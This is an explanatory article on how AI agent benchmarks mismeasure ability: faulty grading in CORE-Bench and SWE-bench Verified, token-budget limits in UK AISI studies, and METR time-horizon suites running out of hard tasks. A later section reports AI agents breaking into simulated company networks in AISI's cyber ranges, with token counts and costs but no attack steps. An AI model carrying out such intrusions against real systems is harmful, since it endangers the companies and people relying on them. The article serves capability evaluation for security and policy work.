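When Siegel and colleagues built CORE-Bench, the best agent passed about a fifth of the tasks. Most failures happened long before grading mattered, often because an agent kept trying to install the same package. Agents therefore produced little correct work that the checker could wrongly reject.

Suppose eight of the 45 tasks have faulty grading and are no harder than the others. An agent that can do a fifth of the tasks will lose one or two passes, which are hard to spot among 36 genuine failures. An agent that can do almost all of them will lose seven or eight, and these will make up most of its failures. Opus 4.5 failed ten tasks with Claude Code. Seven of the failures came from grading faults, one from the impossible task, and two from the model's own mistakes.

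The team added that the strong agent often used a correct method the benchmark's designers hadn't expected, as happened with the rebooked flights in τ²-bench. The team concluded that automated grading was adequate up to a score of about 80 percent, and that the rest needed checking by hand.

SWE-bench Verified has a similar history, even though OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping only 500. In June 2025, Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five leading agents could solve. They judged 14 of them invalid and estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the whole benchmark was faulty.

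In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI found flaws in about 82 of the 138 problems it examined. That is 16 percent of the benchmark, even if all the other problems are sound. Part of the increase may reflect different standards, since OpenAI used at least six engineers for each problem, while Brand and Denain relied on their own judgement.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the repair. Another 18.8 percent had tests for features that the problem description left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function together. The description given to the agent covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three, so models often made the requested repair and still failed.

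An agent that failed all 82 flawed problems and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, and progress had slowed. But 83.6 percent was not a firm limit, because some models had been exposed to the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the problem description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's later release history. Flawed tests lowered scores and leaked answers raised them on the same kind of problem, so the total score could hide a change in either effect.

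OpenAI estimated in its later audit of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. OpenAI also gave a second reason why faults come to light as models improve. Strong models can help inspect the tests, problem descriptions and records of failed runs, which used to be too expensive to do at scale.

Correcting overly strict tests does not keep them from passing inadequate work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written repairs. They would have rejected many that had passed the automated tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written repairs that these projects had adopted, so METR measured the agents against that baseline.

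### What a second audit of CORE-Bench found

The December corrections concerned answers that the script had wrongly rejected. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also checked the runs that had passed. They used language models to search the transcripts for failed runs in which the agent had reproduced the paper properly and passed runs in which it hadn't, then read the flagged transcripts themselves.

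The researchers found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. Seven had faulty grading, four were unsolvable, three had unclear questions and one had a wrong answer in the key. One task had produced the same answer in all three original runs, but when several agents failed it without any visible mistake, the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied.

In 20 tasks, four of which also contained errors, an agent could find the answer without reproducing anything. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a graph, which an agent could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a standard order. Another required only a count of rows in a data file that came with the paper. Because of these shortcuts, the corrected score of 95 percent may overstate the agent's ability to reproduce research, which the score of 42 percent had understated.

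Thirty-one of the 45 tasks had a problem. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16, repaired 15 and added ten new ones, which made a 39-task benchmark called CORE-Bench v1.1. It was saturated from the start, with the best agent passing all 39 tasks and several others passing 38.

To test whether this success depended on familiar subjects, the researchers assembled another 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. The 12 agents they tested scored between 84 and 100 percent, and the top five were statistically indistinguishable. This is weak evidence that the five are equally good, because the formula they used deliberately treats the 19 tasks as if there were only about four. Even a score of 70 percent would have counted as tied with a perfect score.

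The new benchmark also complicates the explanation of Opus 4.5's low score. In v1.1, Opus 4.5 passed 82.1 percent of tasks with CORE-Agent and 89.7 percent with Claude Code, a difference of only three tasks. Its successor, Opus 4.6, got the perfect score with CORE-Agent, which should not have happened if the old scaffold's instructions hampered strong models in general. But GPT-5.4 scored 51.3 percent with CORE-Agent and 94.9 percent with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, so the old scaffold still hid much of what some models could do.

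The conditions were also unequal because CORE-Agent had up to five hours for each task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer when the time ran out.

A scaffold's name doesn't fully describe it, because different versions can produce different results. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40 percent higher with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one. With the later version, the model ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text.

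### Differences between agents with the same score

Nadgir and colleagues object to the usual practice of discarding a benchmark once the best agents all score highly. On v1.1, Opus 4.5 had the same accuracy in CORE-Agent as in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. But of the 39 tasks, each agent passed six that the other failed. Choosing the best of three scaffolds for each task would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score. That score would partly reflect luck, because it counts the best of three attempts, but it shows that the model was capable of passing every task.

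The transcripts help explain what the scaffolds changed. GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a graph in 56 percent of its runs with CORE-Agent and in 1 percent with Codex CLI. Reading a graph worked well after the paper's code had run properly, but agents that resorted to it after abandoning the code were right only about half the time. Across all scaffolds, agents succeeded in 95.2 percent of cases when they found the cause of an error and fixed it directly, and in 67.8 percent when they rewrote the paper's code from scratch.

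Two agents with the same accuracy differed substantially in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, both scored 97.4 percent, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60 percent less, a difference the accuracy score could not show.

The researchers also ran five agents five more times each to test their reliability. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent from run to run. All the agents were bad at judging their own work. They succeeded in 93 percent of runs, but afterwards they reported an average confidence of 32 percent. Their confidence fell as they made more errors with their tools, although the number of errors was unrelated to whether they eventually succeeded. None did better than chance at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Even the most accurate agents could therefore become much better at judging their own work, which users would care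 about, without any change in the standard score.

### Measuring the help an agent gives

High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't establish that an agent is useful to a researcher, who may lose time correcting its mistakes. Nadgir and colleagues tested whether an agent helps, using 20 papers outside the benchmark, half from machine learning and half from social science. Five people with master's degrees in data science each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, working alone on five and with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI on the other five. The researchers assigned papers and conditions at random and limited each session to three hours.

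Some papers are harder than others and some people work faster, so the researchers estimated the effect with a regression that allows for both:

$$\log(\text{duration}) = \alpha + \beta M + \gamma_{\text{paper}} + \delta_{\text{person}} + \varepsilon$$

Here *M* is 1 if the person worked without the agent and 0 otherwise, and ε is the remaining random variation. The estimate of β was 0.7485, which means people without the agent took about 2.1 times as long (e^0.7485 ≈ 2.11). The reported standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 for this ratio.

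The true speedup is probably larger. Five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit, and none of the sessions with it did. The analysis counts those five as three hours long, although finishing the work would have taken longer. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the person started the agent and it did all the work.

The five participants were co-authors of the study and knew when they had the agent's help, which could have affected how they worked. The machine-learning papers had all won awards and may have been better documented than most. The researchers had no independently verified results to check against, so they measured speed but couldn't tell whether the agent made the reproductions more accurate.

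The experiment tested only one model. To find out whether a newer model helps people more than an older one with the same benchmark score, researchers would have to give people both. With five participants, they could detect only a large difference.

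## Token budgets that stop agents before they finish

Evaluators have to stop a run at some point, so most limit its time, steps or tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and the number an agent uses largely determines what the run costs. The count usually includes everything the model rereads at each step, so an agent can use a million tokens without writing much. An agent that reaches the limit fails the task even if it would have finished with a larger budget, as happened to the bookkeeping agent that needed 50 steps and had only 30.

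The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured how much these limits matter. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used seven benchmarks to test 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though they ran all seven on only two models. "Inference compute" is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during training.

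### How the institute tested larger budgets

The main experiment used three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They took five tests:

- TerminalBench, 86 tasks at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, 100 software-repair problems
- FrontierMath, 12 problems in advanced mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam, 100 expert questions from many subjects
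- HealthBench, 100 difficult medical conversations, marked against criteria that physicians wrote

The researchers added AISI's existing results from two security tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent exploits a weakness in a system to find hidden text. The other, called The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

Agents had between 5 and 30 million tokens per run in the main experiment, depending on the benchmark, and 50 or 100 million in the security tests. Whenever an agent's history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model, so the agent could work for longer without losing track of what it had done. Agents could also submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs of the main experiment, the agent learned after each submission whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how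 many points it had earned). In the other half, it received only an acknowledgement. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

All the models used the same simple scaffold. CORE-Bench showed that a shared scaffold can suit some models much better than others, so the results may still understate what some of them can do.

### A score for every budget

McFadyen and colleagues replace the single score with a cumulative success curve, which gives the score for every budget up to the limit. For *N* runs it is

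$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where *sᵢ* is the best mark that run *i* ever earns and *κᵢ* is the number of tokens it had used when it first earned that mark. The term **1**(*κᵢ* ≤ *t*) equals 1 if the run had got there within *t* tokens and 0 if it hadn't. On a pass-or-fail test, *S*(*t*) is simply the share of runs that had produced a correct answer by the time they had used *t* tokens.

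Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks once. Each solves four within a million tokens. The older model solves one more after 3 million and no others. The newer model solves four more, after 2, 4, 6 and 9 million.

| Budget | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 40% |
| 3 million | 50% | 50% |
| 5 million | 50% | 60% |
| 10 million | 50% | 80% |

An evaluator who stops runs at 1 or 3 million tokens will report a tie between the newer model and the older one. Those runs end before the newer model pulls ahead, so rereading the transcripts could at most turn up promising unfinished work.

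Evaluators can get the whole curve from one set of long runs by checking where each run stood at every smaller budget. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) uses this method to test whether agents had enough tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's curve in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR's researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million. The method assumes that an agent works the same way with a small budget as with a large one until its tokens run out. METR notes that an agent short of tokens might instead "panic" and submit many of its answers at the end.

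The curve also overstates the agent's performance, because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues also counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, which they consider closer to real use. Scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't fall.

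Feedback makes the scoring even more lenient. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points to the success rate when agents learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. Someone who asks a model a hard physics question usually can't tell it which guesses are wrong. A programmer with good software tests can give it similar feedback, as can an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked, so the scoring is more realistic for software and security than for exam questions.

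Repeated guessing would also inflate the scores if the marker sometimes accepted wrong answers. The marker for Humanity's Last Exam was GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against two stronger models. It accepted only one of the 2,186 answers that both stronger models marked wrong and rejected 12 percent of those they both marked right, so its errors can't explain the gains.

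### Gains beyond the usual limits

To find out what ordinary tests miss, the researchers estimated a typical published token budget for each benchmark and measured how much the score rose between that budget and their own limit.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Study's limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
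| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The figures after ± appear to be the spread between models. For the two benchmarks with large gains, the spread is almost as large as the gain, so some models must have gained much more than others.

The FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems. The problems are also public, and the newer models may have been trained on them. The best models have since scored far higher. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the benchmark's hardest tier.

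The table shows small gains for the two software benchmarks, but gains can't be compared directly across benchmarks because the budgets grew by different factors. FrontierMath's grew tenfold, while TerminalBench's grew by only a factor of 1.4. Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench gains about 9 points, FrontierMath 12, Humanity's Last Exam 6, SWE-Bench Pro 1 and HealthBench 0.1. This conversion is rough because it assumes a steady rate of improvement, but it fits the study's finding that all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit.

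The typical budgets used for the software tests are also high. TerminalBench gives agents between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain from the top of that range. The median time limit is only 15 minutes, so agents probably stop much nearer the bottom on most tasks. For SWE-Bench Pro, published limits range from 50 to 250 steps, which the researchers estimate at about 0.5 to 16 million tokens.

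This largely explains why AISI has also published a much higher figure for software. Its *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research for a wider audience, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25 percent when the budget grew from 1 to 10 million tokens. That comparison starts near the bottom of TerminalBench's usual range. By 7.3 million tokens, the agents had made nearly all of the gain, with only 1.3 points left.

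The 25 percent is probably also a relative increase rather than a gain of 25 points. The same post gives an increase of about 22 percent for Humanity's Last Exam, but the paper's average gain there is only 11.9 points, over an even wider range of budgets. If both figures are relative, a software score that ended at about 66 percent, close to the average for these two benchmarks, would have started at about 53 percent, a gain of 13 points. Evaluators who use the shorter limits would miss most of this gain.

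Readers of published scores often can't tell which limits the evaluators used. The researchers collected 61 published sources that describe tests on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

### What a flat curve means

If the curve has levelled off before the limit, a larger budget may seem pointless. To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

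$$g = \frac{S(\text{limit}) - S(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The remaining growth is classed as weak if *g* is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, every model's curve flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, results were mixed, with no clear pattern by model or company.

However, many runs ended long before the agent had used its budget. The scaffold ended a run once the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, to avoid paying for repetitive loops. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 31 percent of runs ended this way and only 0.3 percent ran out of tokens. Nearly all the agents that failed had stopped changing their answers. The small gain between 16 and 30 million tokens is therefore weak evidence about what they could have done with a scaffold that was better at getting them to try something new. On TerminalBench,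 by contrast, 39 percent of the failed runs with feedback used the whole budget.

Another way to use a large budget is to divide it among several fresh attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a single long run solved 41.7 percent of the questions on average, and ten runs with a tenth of the tokens each solved 60.6 percent between them. The three benchmarks that give agents tools gained only 3 to 6 points. HealthBench gained most, rising from 50.1 to 78.4 percent, even though its curve for single runs was flat. (For this comparison, a run passed if it scored above the median.)

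The HealthBench gain may be overstated because the marks on that test are noisy. The researchers argue that the marker was too generous about as often as it was too harsh, so its errors cancel out. That would be true of an average, but the highest of ten noisy marks tends to be one that was too generous. Dividing the budget also helps a user only if the user can identify the best attempt.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, worked out when fresh attempts become the better investment. They compared solutions using Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose one person keeps the best of *n* independent attempts at a problem and another keeps the best of *m*. Any of the *n* + *m* attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the odds that it belongs to the first person are *n* to *m*. The difference in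 rating is then

$$400\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)$$

Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds exactly 400 points on any problem. An agent in a single long run should improve faster than this if it learns anything useful from its earlier work.

Liu and colleagues gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems. Several agents beat the 400-point rate at first, but in the pooled results all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. On a shape-packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens across three runs beat one long run by 264 points, which corresponds to winning about 82 percent of comparisons, and beat ten short runs by 355 points. An evaluator who gave the agent one long run would have seen its progress slow and might have blamed the model, even though splitting the same budget across three runs gave a better result.

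Some of the slowdown probably does reflect a weakness in the agents. On programming contest problems, the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook agents whose progress had flattened within a day.

More spending also barely raises scores on some tests, at least within the range researchers have tried. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents solved more of an offensive security benchmark as their budgets grew. On a defensive benchmark, doubling one model's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per task raised its score by only 0.9 points, with an interval from −4.9 to +6.9.

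### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks the older one never could, solves the same tasks more often, or uses fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They define reach as the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run uses.

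The researchers estimated how each of these changed with a model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The table gives the resulting difference between the oldest and newest model on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
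| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | no clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | no clear change | −49% |

Newer models could solve more tasks on every benchmark and were more reliable on all but HealthBench. They saved tokens less consistently, on four benchmarks. This comparison could have been misleading because newer models also solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. But the savings on those four benchmarks remained when the comparison included only tasks that every model could solve.

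A test with a single low limit can't separate these three kinds of progress. Suppose a task takes the old model 4 million tokens and the new one 1 million. With a limit of 2.5 million, only the new model solves it, and the evaluators will think it has learned to do something its predecessor couldn't. With a limit of 10 million, both solve it and the score shows no progress, although the new model uses a quarter of the tokens. Evaluators can see what changed only if they record how many tokens each success took.

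Newer models usually kept some lead even at low limits, because on every benchmark they tended to start solving tasks at smaller budgets. Their lead grew with the budget on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where they gained more from each additional token. On the other three benchmarks in the table, release date had little to do with how quickly scores rose. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set.

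### Cyberattacks that take tens of millions of tokens

Budgets have mattered most in security testing, where underestimating a model's abilities could leave governments and companies unprepared. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, explains that larger budgets used to make little difference because models got stuck and couldn't recover. Models released since November 2025 could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At that limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

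AISI summarises its security results as a time horizon, a measure that METR also uses for software. The 80 percent horizon is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that a model has an 80 percent chance of completing. For the strongest models, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

The larger budget also made progress look faster. Among the leading models of the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months can't be fairly compared with either, because it covered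 a longer period and left out the strongest recent models.

The 14-hour figure is shaky. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task the models attempted. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few human experts have been timed on them. In May, AISI considered it impossible to calculate horizons for runs without the 2.5-million-token limit because the models succeeded so often. By July it had a statistical method for estimating them, but the tasks were no harder. The trend at 50 million tokens depends on the same estimates, so the 60 percent figure is uncertain too.

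One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same range of budgets. This result is easier to trust because both figures are well within the range of task lengths that AISI tested.

AISI chose the low limit to keep results comparable over time and scores low enough to measure. When tasks are too easy, a loose budget lets the best agents solve everything. A tight budget leaves room for scores to rise, but the test then partly measures how quickly an agent works.

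Harder tests avoid this problem, and one of them came close to producing the tie in the worked example. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped that run about 3 percent of the way through, and all three models would very probably have scored zero.

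A misconfigured router gave the agents in this test a better starting position than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network against them. These weaknesses affect how well the result applies to real companies, but they don't explain why two models succeeded and the third did not.

### Spending more per task and attempting larger tasks

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that attributing a newer model's better results to higher token use, rather than to greater capability, confuses two reasons for higher spending. The model may spend more on the same task, or it may take on larger tasks, which would also cost more for a person to do.

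The post separates them by comparing the model's cost with what a person would charge for the same work. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour, and an old agent can do a one-hour job for $5, or 5 percent of the expert's fee. If a new agent does a ten-hour job for $50, it still costs 5 percent of the expert's fee but can do larger jobs. If it instead needs $50 for a one-hour job that the old agent couldn't do, it costs 50 percent of the fee, and the developer can't repeat that kind of gain many times before the agent costs more than the expert.

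The author suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models taking on larger tasks, but the post's graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea. AISI's results provide some real evidence. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own security tasks. Tokens rose roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0:

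$$\text{tokens} \propto (\text{human time})^{b}, \qquad 0.7 \lesssim b \lesssim 1.0$$

With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. With 0.7, it needs about five times as many. In either case, agents don't use more tokens per hour of human work as the tasks get longer, which fits the idea that they spend more because they take on larger tasks. (AISI's own round numbers, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, suggest a much steeper rise than its exponent does.)

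*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar exponent of 0.64 for GPT-5.4 on mathematical programming puzzles. Both results include only tasks that agents solved. Long tasks that would have taken very many tokens are more likely to fail and be excluded, so the data understate the exponent.

How long an individual task takes a human is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared the two on coding tasks and found a rank correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean both put the tasks in the same order. About 6.7 percent of the tasks that engineers rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

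Agents also differ in how much they achieve with the same number of tokens. On a test of designing electronic circuit layouts, *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) reports an average score of 0.75 for GPT-6 Astra with 11.2 million tokens per task, and 0.48 for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, with 34.5 million. Token prices vary by model, so an evaluator who wants to know which agent is the better value has to compare them at equal cost rather than at equal token counts.

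Even the largest security tasks cost no more than a few hours of most experts' time. Help Net Security reports a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's.

A fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens is much stricter for some tasks than for others. An agent gets 2.5 million tokens per hour of human work on a one-hour task, but about 200,000 on a 12-hour task. Evaluators could set budgets in proportion to human time so that the limit isn't strictest for the longest tasks. They would still need to look at the curves, since some short tasks need a great many tokens.

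## Time horizons and test suites that run out of hard tasks

A larger token budget reveals more of an agent's ability only if the test includes tasks hard enough to need it. AISI's 14-hour estimate was unreliable because it exceeded the length of AISI's longest security task, which takes an expert 12 hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had the same problem with its software tasks in 2026, when the best agents began to solve even the longest ones.

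### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which AISI also uses for its security results. An agent's 50 percent horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the agent is expected to complete half the time. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

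METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody attempts a task, or nobody finishes it, a researcher estimates the time instead. Each agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the formula, which is equivalent to

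$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50 percent horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and *β* is 1. It should pass 80 percent of its attempts at one-hour tasks, 50 percent at four-hour tasks and 20 percent at 16-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore one hour.

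The curve describes an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Estimates at the edge of the suite

To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to one half, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed humans on only five of those 31. METR noted that even the new suite had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do.

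Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* counts 19 software tasks in the suite that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The table compares the estimate for Opus 4.6 with those for three earlier models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
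| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12 |

The first three rows predate METR's March correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. That change is small compared with the width of the last interval. METR's David Rein, quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

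METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The chart clearly showed that the new models were better than the old ones, but the suite could no longer measure how much better.

### Why easy tasks carry so little information

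Item response theory explains why the intervals widen. Its two-parameter logistic curve gives the chance that a test-taker of ability *θ* passes an item:

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The item contributes this much information about *θ*:

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$$

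An item's information is greatest when *P* is one half and shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes almost certain to pass or fail. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information across all items. For a test of 100 items with *a* = 1, this gives the following values.

| | Items match the agent | Items are four units too easy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing each item | 50% | 98.2% |
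| Information per item | 0.25 | 0.0177 |
| Standard error of ability | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Expected passes | 50 | 98.2 |
| Expected passes if ability rises by one unit | 73.1 | 99.3 |

On the matched test, a gain of one unit adds 23 passes, and luck typically moves the count by about five. On the easy test, the same gain adds only 1.1 passes, which is less than the typical effect of luck (1.3). Evaluators would need about 1,400 easy items to get the same precision as they get from the 100 matched items.

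Even the figure of 0.75 is too optimistic, because about 16 percent of the time the agent will pass all 100 easy items, and the results will then put no upper limit on its ability. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further up than down for the same reason. The suite has many tasks that show the model is better than a two-hour agent, but very few that could show it is worse than a 60-hour one.

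### A better agent with a shorter horizon

METR's curve has the same form as the two-parameter curve in item response theory, with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans as difficulty. But METR fits a separate slope for each agent rather than for each item, which has a strange effect near the edge of the suite.

Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes. These failures flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. METR tested how much this matters by altering the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although the altered results are strictly better, the 50 percent horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

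No one has reported a real model improving in exactly this way. But if a version of Opus 4.6 had been just as good at long tasks and had made no careless mistakes on short ones, its headline figure would have been a quarter lower.

A few tasks at the top of the range can also change the estimate a great deal. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons moved by 5 to 10 percent. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks. Opus 4.6 passed one of them every time, whereas Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate because the model is good at optimisation generally. These tasks would affect the estimate less in a suite with more long tasks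 of other kinds.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, thinks people made too much of the suite's ceiling. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that Mythos reached the ceiling only at 50 percent success and is still well below it at 80 or 95 percent. He is right that the same tasks can still detect a gain in reliability, because Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon was about 4 hours, well within the suite's range.

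But the higher thresholds also have weaknesses. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could double recent models' 80 percent horizons. It doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### What METR did next

METR started by finding longer tasks. In April, it published early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents completed coding work that would take people weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program. So some agents could already do certain jobs far longer than any in the suite. But these jobs were unusually well specified, so the results don't establish a horizon of weeks for software work in general.

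A new suite followed on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The suite adds much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

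The new suite's longer tasks are hard enough that the best models still fail some of them, but most of the suite's human times are estimates. METR's March analysis of the old suite suggests that about 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. A task estimated at 40 hours might therefore take 10 hours or 160. These errors tend to inflate the top of the scale, because the tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately ones that someone overestimated.

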